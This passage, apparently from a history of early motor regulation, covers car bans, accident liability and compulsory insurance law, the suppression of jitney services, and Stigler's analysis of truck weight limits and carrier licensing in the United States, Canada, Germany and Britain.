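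The island's ban lasted about a decade and Graubünden's a quarter of a century. Cheap cars reached both places after the war, but the island's farmland was easier to drive across than the Alps, and its legislature could repeal the ban in a single vote, without needing a majority of the electorate.

Bermuda held out longer than either, banning private cars from its roads from 1908 until 1946. Visitors helped bring about the ban, including Mark Twain and Woodrow Wilson, then president of Princeton University, who both backed a petition against cars. Graubünden's resorts had similarly hoped to attract city people with quiet. No railway company could have asked for Bermuda's original ban, because the island had no railway until 1931. The line closed in 1948, two years after cars arrived, though heavy wartime use had already worn it out.

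## Who paid for accidents: liability and compulsory insurance

When the Swiss Federal Court upheld Graubünden's car ban in 1920, its judges remarked that the harm from cars weighed more heavily as long as motorists faced no stricter liability for accidents. Liability is the legal duty to pay for harm. In Britain and most of the United States, a motorist, like a wagon driver, had to pay only if the injured person could prove negligence, a failure to take reasonable care.

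### Whom to sue

On the evening of 25 September 1905, children were skating in Washington Street, Atlanta. Branch Lewis Jr. stepped off the pavement to cross, and a car hit and killed him. The driver, Percy Pybus, was 19 and had no licence. According to the boy's mother, Pybus drove into the crowd at a reckless speed without sounding his horn, although he could have seen the children from a long way off.

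To win damages from Pybus, Mrs Lewis would have had to persuade a jury that his careless driving had killed her son. The boy's own carelessness could also have defeated the claim, though courts expected less care from a child than from an adult. Her evidence was probably strong enough, since a criminal court convicted Pybus of involuntary manslaughter, which takes stronger proof than a claim for money. But Pybus was 19, and few people that age could pay damages for a death. She instead sued Martin Amorous, who owned the car and whose son had lent it to Pybus, and the two proprietors of the garage where Amorous kept it.

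In *Lewis v. Amorous* (1907), Georgia's Court of Appeals threw out the case without a trial. Judge Powell held that the plaintiff had no claim against these defendants even if her account of the facts was true. Employers had to pay for their employees' negligence at work, but borrowing a car did not make Pybus an employee. Her lawyers also argued that the law should treat cars like ferocious animals, whose owners must keep them under control. Powell replied that the danger lay in "the ferocity of those who drive them".

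Powell's rule was fair to an owner who had lent his car to a competent adult, but Mrs Lewis alleged that the defendants had let an inexperienced youth get hold of a large, fast and complicated machine. Powell thought Pybus was old enough to answer for himself, which made the other men's part in the death too remote. This left the family with a good claim against Pybus, who probably could not pay, and none against anyone who could. Powell pointed out that Britain's 1903 Act sometimes held people responsible for letting others misuse a car, and that Georgia had no such law.

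### Chauffeurs, sons and a cotton company's cashier

Even when the driver was an employee, the owner's liability could depend on the purpose of the trip. In one case that Powell cited, a driver taking his employer's car to Philadelphia stopped to wait for a ferry. He agreed to drive someone about a mile back along the road and hit a horse and buggy on the way. The owner did not have to pay, because the driver had left his employer's business. An injured stranger could not know whose errand the driver was on, and the evidence came mainly from the owner and his chauffeur. Some courts helped by presuming that a chauffeur was at work until the owner showed otherwise.

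Sons and daughters were a harder case because they were seldom employees. In 1905 Iowa's supreme court held that a car dealer was not liable when his son frightened a horse while taking a young woman for a holiday drive. From the 1910s, courts in many states, including Georgia, adopted the family purpose doctrine, under which an owner who kept a car for the family's pleasure had to pay if one of the family drove it carelessly. Courts in other states rejected the doctrine as a fiction, because a young man out with his friends was not doing his father's business. A legislature could impose liability directly, as New York did from 1924 by making owners liable for the negligence of anyone who drove with their permission.

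The Supreme Court of Florida held a car's owner liable for an employee's accident on a personal trip, without a statute imposing that liability. In *Southern Cotton Oil Co. v. Anderson* (1920), a cashier named Barrow drove his company's car into Pensacola each day to do its banking and shipping. One day after lunch he went to pick up a young woman and take her to work, then ran an errand for her and hit a motorcyclist, Louis Anderson. The court upheld a $7,500 verdict against the company by three votes to two.

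The Florida majority relied on an old rule that people who put dangerous things into others' hands must answer for the consequences. Judges had applied it to fire, poison and loaded guns, and later to explosives and locomotives. Most courts refused to extend it to cars because a car was not dangerous in itself. The Florida judges disagreed, saying that a car in a garage was almost as harmless as a canary, but so was a locomotive in its shed, and both were dangerous in use. They added that the legislature would not have required number plates, brakes, lights and examined chauffeurs if it had thought cars safe.

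They also checked the evidence for the opposite view. Huddy's textbook on motor law had originally supported it with the Chicago coroner's figures for 1905, which attributed only five of 3,482 deaths to cars. Later editions dropped the figures but kept the conclusion. In 1919 cars killed 420 people in Cook County, which includes Chicago, while railroads killed 208 and streetcars 132. These totals were convincing evidence of how much harm a car could do when driven carelessly, which was the question the case depended on. They did not show that the average car had become more dangerous, since there were far more cars by then.

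The two dissenting judges accepted that there might be good reasons to make owners pay, but thought the legislature should decide. They also objected that Anderson had sued on a different theory, that Barrow was at work when he hit Anderson. In *Herr v. Butler* (1931), the court applied the rule to a driver who was neither the owner's employee nor a member of the household. Carpenter (1952), in *The Dangerous Instrumentality Doctrine*, still called the rule unique to Florida. The rule made owners pay for other people's negligence, but the injured person still had to prove that negligence.

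### Suing the manufacturer

Some accidents were not the fault of anyone on the road. Donald MacPherson was travelling at eight miles an hour in his Buick when the wooden spokes of one wheel crumbled, and the car collapsed and threw him out. He had bought the car from a dealer, so he had no contract with Buick. Since an English case of 1842 about a broken mail coach, courts had generally held that a supplier owed a duty of care only to the people it had contracted with. New York's courts allowed exceptions for things that threatened life, such as mislabelled poison.

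In *MacPherson v Buick Motor Co* (1916), New York's highest court had to decide whether the exception for poison also covered a car. Cardozo explained that the state's judges had already extended it to a painter's scaffold and a restaurant's coffee urn, neither of which was made to hurt people. He drew a general test from these cases. If a product is reasonably certain to endanger life when badly made, and the manufacturer knows that people other than the buyer will use it without testing it again, the manufacturer must make it carefully. Buick's car could do fifty miles an hour and had seats for three. Buick argued that it owed a duty of care only to the dealer, the one person almost sure not to use the car.

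Chief Judge Bartlett dissented. Buick had bought the wheel from a reputable firm that had already supplied it with 80,000, and none of the others had been found to have defective wood, which suggests that inspections would rarely have found a defect. Cardozo answered that ordinary, simple tests could have revealed the flaw, and that Buick was responsible for the finished car. A manufacturer could spread the cost of testing over every car it sold, while a buyer could hardly test the wood himself.

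Courts in other states adopted Cardozo's rule over the following decades. The rule gave buyers a claim against a company that could usually pay, and it pressed manufacturers to check their cars at a time when safety campaigns focused on drivers and pedestrians. The injured person still had to prove that the manufacturer had been careless.

### Germany makes the keeper pay

Germany's motor vehicle law of 3 May 1909 removed the need to prove fault. Under section 7, the keeper of a vehicle, usually its owner, had to pay for deaths, injuries and damage caused by its operation. Germans call this *Gefährdungshaftung*, liability for creating a danger. Von Gadow's *Die Zähmung des Automobils durch die Gefährdungshaftung*, a study of how Germany's highest court applied the section, describes this liability as taming the automobile.

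The keeper had a narrow defence. He had to show that the accident was unavoidable, that no fault in the vehicle had caused it, and that he and the driver had taken every care the situation required. Under this rule Mrs Lewis would have had to prove only that the car had killed her son. Amorous could have escaped liability by showing that Pybus had taken the car without his knowledge and consent, in which case Pybus would have been liable in his place.

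In return for easier proof, the law limited what a victim could claim. The maximum was 50,000 marks, about $12,000, for one person's death or injury, 150,000 marks for several people in one accident, and 10,000 marks for property. Anyone who wanted more had to prove negligence under the ordinary law. The strict rule did not protect passengers, and it exempted goods vehicles that could not exceed 20 kilometres an hour. Inflation in the early 1920s made the limits almost worthless, so the government had to revise them in 1923.

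Lawyers had debated the question at their national congress in 1902. Supporters of strict liability compared cars with railways, which had faced similar liability in Prussia since 1838. Car makers and motoring clubs replied that private motorists lacked a railway company's resources and that the rule would cripple a young industry. Rural members of parliament were angry about cars speeding on village roads. An earlier bill went to a 14-member committee in 1906, according to an index of the Reichstag's *Kraftfahrzeuge* debates, but did not become law. The limits on damages and the exemption for slow goods vehicles look like concessions to the industry.

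The index also shows that a speaker later told the Reichstag that accidents had fallen since the Act. Any fall might not have been due to strict liability, because the same Act introduced national rules on driving licences. Germany did not require keepers to insure until 1940. Most keepers in 1909 were rich enough to pay damages, but later drivers were less likely to be.

### Claims that nobody paid

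Columbia University sponsored a large American study, funded by the Rockefeller Foundation, that dealt mainly with motorists without money. According to Dougherty's *Review of the Report of the Committee to Study Compensation for Automobile Accidents*, investigators followed up about 8,800 accidents in places ranging from New York and San Francisco to Muncie, Indiana, and recorded what the injured had lost and what anyone had paid them. The committee of lawyers and judges in charge reported in 1932. Lewis, who directed the study, summarises the payments in *The Merits of the Automobile Accident Compensation Plan*.

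| Injury | Insured motorist: victim received something | Uninsured: victim received something | Insured: payment covered the loss | Uninsured: payment covered the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temporary disability | 86% | 27% | 69% | 11% |
| Permanent disability | 96% | 21% | 63% | 5% |
| Death | 88% | 17% | 77% | 7% |

The last two columns make the system look better than it was, because in fatal cases the investigators counted only medical and funeral costs as losses, not the dead person's future earnings. Insurers paid an average of $1,400 in 165 fatal cases, and uninsured motorists paid an average of $80 in 129 fatal cases.

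Lewis admitted that the sample was a tiny share of all accidents. In Connecticut, where investigators checked their information most carefully, uninsured motorists appeared to pay more often than elsewhere, so the study probably exaggerated the gap between insured and uninsured motorists in other places. Part of the gap also reflects who bought insurance, since people with property to protect were more likely to do so. But victims went unpaid whether an uninsured driver was unwilling or unable to pay. Insurers estimated that only 27.3 per cent of American vehicles had liability cover in 1929.

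Victims also had complaints when insurance covered the accident. Insurers often paid weak claims because fighting them cost more, so people with minor injuries could receive more than they had lost. People with permanent disabilities recovered the smallest share of their losses. Half of the permanent disability and fatal cases took more than six months to settle, and lawyers took between 25 and 50 per cent of court awards.

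### Connecticut and Massachusetts

Connecticut and Massachusetts both passed laws in 1925 about motorists who could not pay for the damage they caused. Connecticut did not require drivers to prove they could pay until they had been in a crash, as InsurTech Digital's *A drive through time* explains. Supporters called such rules financial responsibility laws. The American Automobile Association, a national federation of motor clubs, promoted them as an alternative to compulsory insurance, arguing that careful drivers should not have to pay for reckless ones. But the law did nothing for the first person a driver injured. By the time of the Columbia report, 17 states had laws like this, and the committee estimated that they affected fewer than one driver in a hundred.

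From 1 January 1927, owners in Massachusetts could not register a vehicle without insurance of at least $5,000 for one person's injuries and $10,000 for one accident, or an equivalent bond or deposit. Anderson's verdict in Florida would have exceeded the limit by half. A state commission had earlier rejected compulsory insurance, partly because it feared that insurance would make drivers careless. It suggested giving victims a claim on the car itself instead. Blanchard's *Compulsory Motor Vehicle Liability Insurance in Massachusetts* describes how opponents twice tried and failed to force a popular vote on the new law.

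Most insurance companies owned by shareholders opposed compulsory insurance "with all their heart", in Lewis's words, even though it would force people to buy their product. He thought they mainly feared a state insurance fund, since a government that made people buy insurance might soon have to sell it. The companies also said that drivers insured against their will would take more risks, and that insurers would lose the power to turn bad drivers away.

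Insurers' experience in Massachusetts gave them better arguments against compulsory insurance. A state commissioner set the premiums, and motorists had far more votes than insurers. One commissioner, Wesley Monk, resigned when the governor told him to set rates lower than he thought correct. Between 1927 and 1935, claims cost the companies $16.2 million, or 13 per cent, more than the premiums had allowed for. Mutual insurers, which belong to their policyholders, coped better because they spent less, largely by paying no agents' commissions. The largest regularly returned 20 per cent of premiums to its customers.

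Firms with much at stake lost in Massachusetts, where each motorist saw the cost on a single bill and knew which official to blame. Stigler expected such firms to prevail. The commissioner's rates also divided motorists. A Boston owner with a car in the cheapest class paid $31 in 1927 and $65 in 1935, while towns with few accidents objected to any plan for sharing Boston's costs.

Compulsory insurance increased the number of claims. Claims per car in Massachusetts rose by 39 per cent between 1927 and 1933, against 9 per cent in ten other states, while the average claim fell by 14 per cent. Fraud might explain this, but so might genuine claims for small injuries from people who now knew that every driver was insured. Insurers paid nothing in only 8 per cent of the 1,749 accidents that the Columbia investigators studied in Boston and Worcester. The law also made the courts busier, as motor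 cases nearly doubled.

The law did not noticeably change how people drove. Deaths relative to petrol use fell by 32 per cent in Massachusetts between 1926 and 1935, by 25 per cent in the rest of New England, and by 28 per cent in New York, New Jersey and Pennsylvania combined. Blanchard concluded that the figures showed no effect of the law on fatal accidents.

### Britain's version

In 1925 Earl Russell introduced a bill to require £5,000 of cover on every vehicle, according to Commercial Motor's *Road Transport Matters in Parliament*. He did not expect it to pass that session and wanted to collect suggestions. The Royal Commission of 1929 backed compulsory insurance, and Herbert Morrison put it into the Road Traffic Act of 1930. He told the Commons that when poor people were killed or injured, convicting the driver did not help their families if the driver had neither insurance nor money,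 and called this "an intolerable injustice" (Hansard, 1930).

British insurers also opposed compulsion in principle, but they cooperated and promised not to raise premiums merely because of the new law. They had less to fear than American insurers because the government let them set their own premiums. The change was also much smaller. Wilfrid Ashley, Morrison's predecessor, quoted an article in *The Times* according to which well over 90 per cent of motor owners, excluding cyclists, already had insurance or enough money to pay for accidents. Some motorists also objected. Ashley accepted the principle, but the flood of claims in Massachusetts worried him, and he wanted this part of the Act to lapse after three years unless Parliament renewed it. Morrison replied, according to Hansard, that governments found a temporary law easier to renew than to improve, as the Act of 1903 had shown.

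From 1 January 1931 anyone who drove without cover for injuries to others risked a £50 fine, three months in prison and the loss of his licence. Insurers could still refuse a customer, and a poor man could not afford the £15,000 deposit that the Act accepted in place of insurance. Morrison called the man in this position "the one fly in my ointment". A private company could therefore keep someone off the road, a power that councils had never had under the five-shilling licence. Massachusetts handled the problem with an appeal board, which received more than 18,000 complaints about cancelled policies between 1930 and 1935 and upheld the insurers in 37 per cent of them.

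Premiums caused little trouble, but some victims went unpaid. Deak's *Compulsory Liability Insurance Under the British Road Traffic Acts* describes how insurers avoided claims by finding a false statement in the driver's application or a breach of the policy's conditions. A victim might have to sue the driver, bankrupt him and then sue the insurer before learning whether the policy was valid. An Act of 1934 made the insurer pay the victim first in most cases and struck out many of the conditions, such as those on the driver's health or the state of the car. Driving without insurance was harder to stop, because police usually checked certificates only after an accident or when they stopped a vehicle for another reason. Commercial Motor's *The Compulsory Insurance Fiasco* counted 13,642 prosecutions in 1934.

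British law also required victims to prove negligence. In May 1934 the House of Lords passed a bill that would have removed this requirement, but the Commons did not take it up. The Columbia committee wanted to go further than the German law and require insurance that paid fixed benefits to anyone injured by a car, as employers' insurance already did for injured workers. It estimated that this would cost motorists no more than compulsory liability insurance if benefits followed Massachusetts's scale, and up to 61 per cent more if they followed New York's more generous one. No American state adopted such a system until Massachusetts introduced a limited version in 1971.

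### Liability compared with direct rules

Rules set in advance and liability were never strict alternatives. Even the Act of 1865 that introduced the red flag kept the public's right to sue. But rules require more foresight from a government. Parliament had to decide how fast an engine could safely go, and the limits it set for traction engines later applied to petrol cars that nobody had foreseen. Cardozo could apply a principle from cases about poison and coffee urns to a machine that did not exist when the first of those cases arose. Liability also adjusts to circumstances, as the offence of dangerous driving does, so a driver who goes fast on an empty road and hurts nobody owes no damages.

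Liability works only if victims can prove their case, and they often need direct rules to do so. Without a number plate, a victim might not find anyone to sue. Rules of the road also gave juries a standard for judging a driver. In 1935 the highest court in Massachusetts held that drivers who broke some of these rules were liable for injuries even if they had not been negligent. Insurers priced the extra risk at $6.50 a year for a private car, and within months the legislature abolished this form of liability. Legislators and interest groups could therefore shape liability as well as direct rules, as the German limits on damages also suggest.

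Some of the harms that made people hate early cars did not lead to useful legal claims. Dust did each household a little damage and came from hundreds of cars, so suing over it was hardly worthwhile. Parents who kept their children indoors had no injury to show a court. Even a driver who killed someone might owe little or nothing if the victim had no dependants, as the economist William Vickrey later pointed out in *Automobile Accidents*.

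The prospect of paying damages probably did not make drivers careful either. Lewis thought that people drove carefully because they feared a collision or a criminal conviction, and that otherwise all liability insurance would encourage negligence. If he was right, liability had done little for safety, so insuring against it did little harm. Charging bad drivers higher premiums might have restored some incentive to be careful, but the Massachusetts insurance commissioner examined such schemes in 1934 and found no sign that they had reduced accidents in other states. A manufacturer, unlike a driver, could compare the cost of testing wheels with the cost of lawsuits over thousands of cars.

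## Limits on jitneys and trucks, 1914 to 1940

As early as 1915, many North American cities required jitney drivers to carry some form of insurance against injuring other people, at the request of the streetcar companies whose passengers the jitneys were taking. Massachusetts did not require this insurance of private motorists until 1927, and Britain did not until 1931. Streetcar companies and railways campaigned openly against jitneys, buses and trucks, whereas there is very little evidence that railways wanted Britain's red flag law of 1865.

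### Rides for a nickel

"Jitney" was Californian slang for a five-cent coin. On 1 July 1914 L. P. Draper of Los Angeles began carrying passengers in his Model T Ford and, when someone asked the fare, reportedly said that a jitney would do. A few drivers had run similar services before him, but he started in a recession, when many recent car buyers were out of work. Word spread that drivers were clearing $12 to $15 a day. Los Angeles went from about 30 jitneys in October to nearly 1,000 by mid-November, according to the Saturday Evening Post's *Will Uber Share the Jitney's Fate?* (2015). The standard study, Eckert and Hilton's *The Jitneys* (1972), puts the number in the United States at 62,000 by the summer of 1915. Davis's *Competition's Moment* (1989) estimates that Canada had another 3,500 to 3,800.

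Jitneys charged the same nickel fare as streetcars, but they came more often and went up to twice as fast. Streetcars were also badly crowded. In Toronto in March 1914, 42 per cent of passengers in the evening rush had to stand. Saltzman and Solomon report in *Jitney Operations in the United States* that jitneys in Paterson, Bridgeport and Detroit took as many as half of the rush-hour passengers on the streets where they competed with streetcars.

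The streetcar companies claimed large losses. According to Reason's *Taxis and Jitneys*, the Los Angeles company put its loss at $3 million a year, which would be 60 million fares at five cents each. Winnipeg's company blamed jitneys for more than $1 million in lost fares between 1915 and April 1918, and its $100 shares fell to $36, according to Taxi Library's *Winnipeg Cab History*. The companies had good reason to exaggerate, and the recession and the spread of private cars were hurting them too. By Eckert and Hilton's account, jitneys took in far more than the streetcars lost. Since both charged five cents, many jitney passengers must have been people who would otherwise have walked or stayed at home.

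### What the cities required

Councils began to write rules within months. One on the Pacific coast proposed that each jitney display its route and stay within three blocks of it. The ordinance would also have barred drivers from refusing passengers because of race or colour, and required a light to be kept on above the back seat to discourage courting couples. The Saturday Evening Post reported that jitney owners supported many of the terms but wanted a cheaper licence. The mayor vetoed the ordinance because he thought it too weak.

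Davis describes the usual Canadian terms, which were much like the American ones.

| Requirement | Reason for it | Effect on jitneys |
|---|---|---|
| A seat for every passenger | Young people rode on the doors and running boards at speed | Lower takings at busy times |
| A light over the rear seat at night | Fears about sexual behaviour | Almost no cost |
| Fixed routes and continuous service | Reliable transport | Drove out part-time drivers |
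| Annual licence fee | City revenue | Cut profits, though cities could rarely charge more than $5 a seat |
| Bond of $1,000 to $5,000 per vehicle | Payment for accident victims | Cost the driver $120 to $250 a year, in advance |

The seating rule dealt directly with a real danger. The rules on routes and hours hurt drivers who picked up a few passengers on the way to work, but they helped those who stayed in the business, because commuters could now rely on finding a car. About half the drivers in each city had already wanted such a system. Drivers who had been in the trade for a few months were already trying to keep others out, and their associations even helped the streetcar companies draft rules against part-timers.

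Bond requirements hurt jitneys more than any other rule. Drivers had to buy a bond from an insurer to guarantee payment if they injured someone and had no money. A Canadian jitney driver could clear at most $2 to $2.50 a day, so a typical premium of $200 to $250 took 80 to 125 days' earnings. In mid-1915, Canadian insurers refused to cover jitneys at any price, so drivers turned to small American firms. These firms often failed, leaving hundreds of jitneys unable to run until their owners found another insurer. In 1919 an American streetcar expert concluded that "nothing amounts to anything except a rigid bond".

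There was still a sound argument for the bond. The Toronto Star asked in 1915 what compensation an injured citizen could get "if the driver has no money", and the Columbia University study later showed how often victims got none. But in Canada the requirement applied to no other users of the streets, so a private motorist could injure the same citizen while uninsured. Jitneys covered more miles than most private cars and carried passengers who had to trust the driver, which might justify asking more of them. It does not explain why everyone else needed no insurance, or why cities that worried about victims waited so long to deal with the far more numerous private cars.

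### The streetcar companies and their allies

Streetcar companies did little to hide their purpose. The general manager of Hamilton's system said that jitneys would go out of business under "even a small proportion" of the rules streetcars had to follow. In May 1915, Commercial Motor's *Will the Jitneys Come to London* told British readers that American tramway companies were doing all they could to restrain their competitors, and that the size of the bonds and fees depended on the local company's influence.

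The streetcar companies also had a reasonable complaint. They paid city taxes and had to run regular services to thinly settled suburbs at a flat fare, which they said they could afford only because short trips near the centre were profitable. Jitney drivers took these trips and left the suburbs to the streetcars. They often drove just ahead of a streetcar and picked up the people waiting for it, while the company paid to maintain the timetable.

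Davis thinks the companies misunderstood their own costs. Rush-hour passengers were expensive to carry because they needed extra cars and crews that stood idle for the rest of the day. Vancouver's system needed 70 per cent more cars at its peak in December 1913 than for its basic service. Jitneys that ran only at rush hour could therefore have saved the companies money and spared their passengers some of the worst crowding. His argument is plausible for rush hour, but many jitneys ran all day and took off-peak fares too.

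Davis also warns against concluding that streetcar companies controlled city governments. Most people disliked the companies, and politicians could win more votes by annoying the companies than by helping them. The companies succeeded because other groups also wanted jitneys restricted. Streetcar workers feared for their jobs, and most trade unions supported them. Suburban homeowners had paid for houses near a streetcar line and did not want to lose the line. Shopkeepers in the centre blamed jitneys for congestion.

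City governments also had a financial interest in limiting jitneys, because they taxed the streetcar companies' monopoly profits and could not collect nearly as much from hundreds of drivers who barely made a living. Some cities owned the streetcars themselves. Calgary allowed only about half a dozen jitneys. They served an army camp, because the city did not want to extend its own streetcar line to a base that might close after the war.

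Cities usually ended jitney service by granting a monopoly on carrying passengers. Vancouver and Winnipeg gave their streetcar companies exclusive rights in 1918, Ottawa followed in 1923 and Hamilton in 1926, and each city got something in return, such as a new bus route or a longer line. Taxi Library reports bans in Winnipeg and 125 other Canadian and American cities. In Hamilton, dozens of drivers defied the ban for four months in 1928 and were fined a total of $45,000, at $20 a ticket. Toronto still had 268 licensed jitneys in 1923. The city's public transport commission gained a veto over licences the next year, and by 1927 only one jitney was left.

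American numbers fell sooner. The trade magazine *The Motor Bus* estimated that there were 24,000 jitneys in 1916, while Eckert and Hilton give 62,000 for 1915, although the two counts may not be comparable. Few American cities reported any jitneys after 1919. Regulation was one cause, but many drivers also forgot to allow for wear and tear, ran their Fords until they fell apart and could not afford to replace them. In Ottawa, one service took in $2.70 on its first day and closed after four days for lack of passengers.

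### Whether the bans mattered

Suppressing jitneys did not save the streetcar. The Saturday Evening Post's *Way Before Uber* (2022) notes that buses, which were cheaper to run, began to replace streetcars in the 1920s, and that many cities had to take over and subsidise the buses in the 1950s. Eckert and Hilton blamed the suppression of jitneys for much of what Americans disliked about urban transport half a century later. They argued that a quicker and more flexible form of public transport would have kept people from buying their own cars.

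Davis takes the claim seriously but notes that Eckert and Hilton did not try to prove it systematically. Car ownership was growing so quickly that jitneys could hardly have stopped it, and many jitney passengers probably wanted a car anyway. The best evidence that jitneys could have lasted comes from places that tolerated them. In Jersey City, Mayor Frank Hague protected them from the streetcar company, and they developed into dozens of small bus firms. In St Louis, jitneys called service cars ran until 1965. A 1957 survey found that, on the routes where they competed with streetcars, they carried about 70 per cent of midday passengers and half of rush-hour passengers at the same 20-cent fare. The consultant who reported this recommended closing them down as "parasitical".

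St Louis was a large city with busy routes, and jitneys would not have made money in a thinly populated suburb. But the service cars had competed with streetcars for decades, so free entry did not inevitably destroy regular services, contrary to what the companies predicted in 1915.

### Stigler's test of truck weights

Trucks threatened the railways as jitneys had threatened streetcars. Before 1925 trucks worked almost entirely within cities, but by 1930 they carried about 4 per cent of intercity freight, measured in ton-miles. Every state soon limited their size and weight. These limits mattered more than licensing because they applied to farmers' trucks as well as those of haulage firms.

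In *The theory of economic regulation*, Stigler used the limits of 1932 and 1933 to test whether regulation followed economic interests. He identified three interested groups and predicted how each would affect a state's limit.

- Farmers who owned trucks would want to load them heavily, so limits should be higher where farms had more trucks. He measured this by trucks per 1,000 farm workers.
- Railways lost most traffic to trucks on short journeys, so they should have fought hardest, and won lower limits, where the average rail journey for freight was short.
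- The public would worry about damage to roads, so limits should be higher where more of the roads had a hard, high-quality surface.

He then ran a regression, a calculation that estimates how much a limit changes with each factor when the other two stay the same. For four-wheel trucks, his equation gives the limit in thousands of pounds:

limit = 12.28 + 0.0336 × farm trucks + 0.0287 × miles of rail haul + 0.2641 × percentage of good roads

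Illinois had 114.7 farm trucks per 1,000 workers, an average rail haul of 207.9 miles, and good surfaces on 9.85 per cent of its roads. The equation predicts a limit of about 24,700 pounds, and the actual limit was 24,000. Stigler ran a separate equation for six-wheel trucks. The figures in brackets below are t-values, which compare each estimate with its margin of error. Economists usually treat a t-value of about 2 or more as a sign that the result is not due to chance.

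| Change in the state | Four-wheel limit | Six-wheel limit |
|---|---|---|
| 100 more trucks per 1,000 farm workers | 3,360 lb higher (3.99) | 4,370 lb higher (2.01) |
| 100 miles longer average rail haul | 2,870 lb higher (2.77) | 7,880 lb higher (2.97) |
| 10 percentage points more good roads | 2,641 lb higher (about 3) | 2,528 lb higher (1.15) |
| Share of the variation explained | 50% | 24% |

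All six estimates had the sign Stigler expected. He wrote that all three factors were statistically significant, but for six-wheel trucks the effect of good roads could easily be chance. He concluded that the limits matched the interests of farmers, railways and the public. This is more modest than the result people often attribute to him, since one of his three factors was the public's interest in its roads.

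The evidence for the railways' influence is that states with longer rail hauls had higher weight limits, but Carrigan and Coglianese offer another explanation. Rail hauls are longer in thinly populated states, where heavy trucks also endanger fewer people, so a legislature that cared only about safety might allow heavier trucks. Stigler could have tested this by adding population density to his equation, but he did not.

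Stigler's own data give the density explanation only limited support. New York, Connecticut, Massachusetts and New Jersey were crowded states with short rail hauls, yet they had four of the five highest limits for four-wheel trucks. The effect of rail hauls therefore appears only after the equation allows for the many farm trucks and good roads in those states, so the case against the railways depends heavily on how well he measured those two factors. His road measure is doubtful, as he admitted, because a state with many trucks has more reason to build good roads.

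Coglianese's *Assessing Stigler’s Economic Theory of Regulation*, in The Regulatory Review, calls Stigler's analysis "crude". The analysis also falls short of Carpenter and Moss's standard of proof, because a regression cannot show that a railway asked a legislature for anything.

Stigler briefly mentions better evidence from Texas and Louisiana. Both states limited a truck to a load of 7,000 pounds if it served two or more railway stations, where it competed with the trains, but allowed 14,000 pounds if it served only one. The number of stations on a truck's route doesn't change how much it wears out roads or strains bridges, so the difference makes no sense as protection for roads, but it does fit the railways' interests.

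The regression also badly underestimates how strict these two states were. It predicts a limit of about 19,600 pounds for a four-wheel truck in Louisiana, while Stigler calculated 13,400 from the state's rule. He left both states out of his six-wheel equation because he could not convert their limits. The railways' influence there is much clearer from the law than from the statistics. Carpenter, one of Stigler's sternest critics, accepts in the collection by Lancieri and colleagues that the restrictions on new trucking firms in this period came mainly from railway interests.

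### Certificates for American truckers

Weight limits made trucks less efficient, but anyone could still buy one. Railways and established road carriers also wanted to control who could enter the business. According to an account from the Cato Institute, a free-market think tank, railway lawsuits and the resulting court decisions mainly drove state regulation of trucks and buses between 1914 and 1931. California's regulators, for example, began to control motor carriers only after railways sued them.

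The usual tool was a certificate of public convenience and necessity, which a carrier had to obtain before offering a service to the public. The Supreme Court limited its use in 1925 in *Buck v. Kuykendall*. Washington State had refused Buck a certificate to run a passenger service between Seattle and Portland because railways and other road services already covered the route. Justice Louis Brandeis wrote that a state could apply rules protecting safety or the highways to interstate traffic, but that the main purpose of Washington's rule was "the prohibition of competition". States could still use certificates for journeys within their borders, but only Congress could use them to control interstate journeys.

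Truckers later joined the campaign. During the Depression, many states passed laws on entry and prices at the request of trucking companies, sometimes joined by railways. The federal government also let industries draw up codes that limited competition, until the Supreme Court struck down the system in 1935. The established truckers then asked for federal regulation, according to the Cato Institute. The Interstate Commerce Commission, which already regulated the railways and would run the new system, also supported this.

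The Motor Carrier Act of 1935 required a certificate from any firm that carried goods or passengers between states for the general public. Carriers could claim one by showing that they were already operating that June. Newcomers had to prove that they were fit to provide the service and that the public needed it. Existing carriers, including railways, could object at a hearing. The Interstate Commerce Commission considered whether they could meet the need just as well and whether a new rival would harm them, so it could reject an applicant because the current service was good enough. Carriers also had to publish their prices in advance, and a competitor could ask the commission to suspend a price for being too low.

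The same Act let the commission set safety standards for vehicles and limit drivers' hours. Those rules addressed the danger of a tired driver or worn brakes, whoever owned the truck. The certificate requirement did not address those dangers, and it exempted factories that carried their own goods, although their trucks were as heavy and took up as much road as a haulier's. Farmers' trucks and trucks carrying unprocessed farm produce were also exempt, which suggests that farmers had as much influence in Congress as Stigler supposed they had in the states.

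The state issues a driving licence to everybody who meets the standard, but it could refuse a certificate however good the driver was. Certificates also became a kind of property, which firms bought and sold for large sums. Since a certificate did nothing to improve a truck or its driver, buyers were paying for the right to trade without new competitors.

Stigler used the commission's records to show that the number of carriers operating under the Act fell by 24 per cent, from about 21,000 in 1944 to about 15,900 in 1966. Over the same period, the freight they carried grew enormously and carriers filed about 80,000 applications for new rights. Mergers explain some of the decline. Many of the applications came from existing firms that wanted more routes, so the commission did not turn away 80,000 newcomers. But a growing industry without barriers would normally attract more firms.

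### British buses and lorries

Britain's railways first tried to join the competition, asking Parliament in 1928 for wider powers to run road services. Commercial Motor's *Railway Bills Before Parliament* reports the debate. E. C. Grenfell, speaking for the railways, said that they had spent £900 million on land and track and paid £14 million a year to maintain the track, while road carriers got theirs free. Opponents feared that the railways would undercut small hauliers, buy them out and then raise prices. One MP, Lamb, said that by "co-ordination" the railways meant eliminating competition. J. H. Thomas, the railway workers' leader, supported the bills, as streetcar unions had supported their employers. The railways got their powers and bought large stakes in established bus companies, which gave them an interest in keeping out new competitors.

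Britain's Road Traffic Act of 1930 introduced bus licensing. Regional traffic commissioners checked the condition of vehicles and licensed drivers and conductors. These controls had a clear safety purpose, since rival crews had been racing each other to the stops. An operator also needed a licence for each route. The commissioners had to consider whether existing services already met the need, and they could set fares. Railways, local councils and other bus companies could object. Racing was a good reason to discipline drivers, but the route licence could shut out a careful operator and protect a careless one, because it depended on whether the route needed more service.

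The government asked Sir Arthur Salter, an economist and former League of Nations official, to chair a conference of railway and road haulage representatives on goods traffic. Its report of 1932 led to the Road and Rail Traffic Act of 1933, which created three kinds of licence:

| Licence | Who needed it | How easy it was to get |
|---|---|---|
| A | Hauliers who carried other people's goods | Existing operators could claim one for the lorries they already ran; newcomers faced objections |
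| B | Firms that carried both their own goods and other people's | Open to objections, and often limited to certain goods or districts |
| C | Firms that carried only their own goods | Almost automatic |

Railways and hauliers could object to an application for an A or B licence on the ground that the district already had enough transport. The applicant then had to show that customers had work which existing carriers could not do, and offering a lower price was rarely enough. As in the United States, a shop could run as many lorries as it liked, so the system limited the number of firms that sold transport but not the amount of traffic.

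Grenfell's complaint about free roads was fair, but refusing licences to new hauliers did not make existing hauliers pay their share. Parliament's 1933 tax increase on heavy lorries was a better remedy because it made their owners pay more towards the roads.

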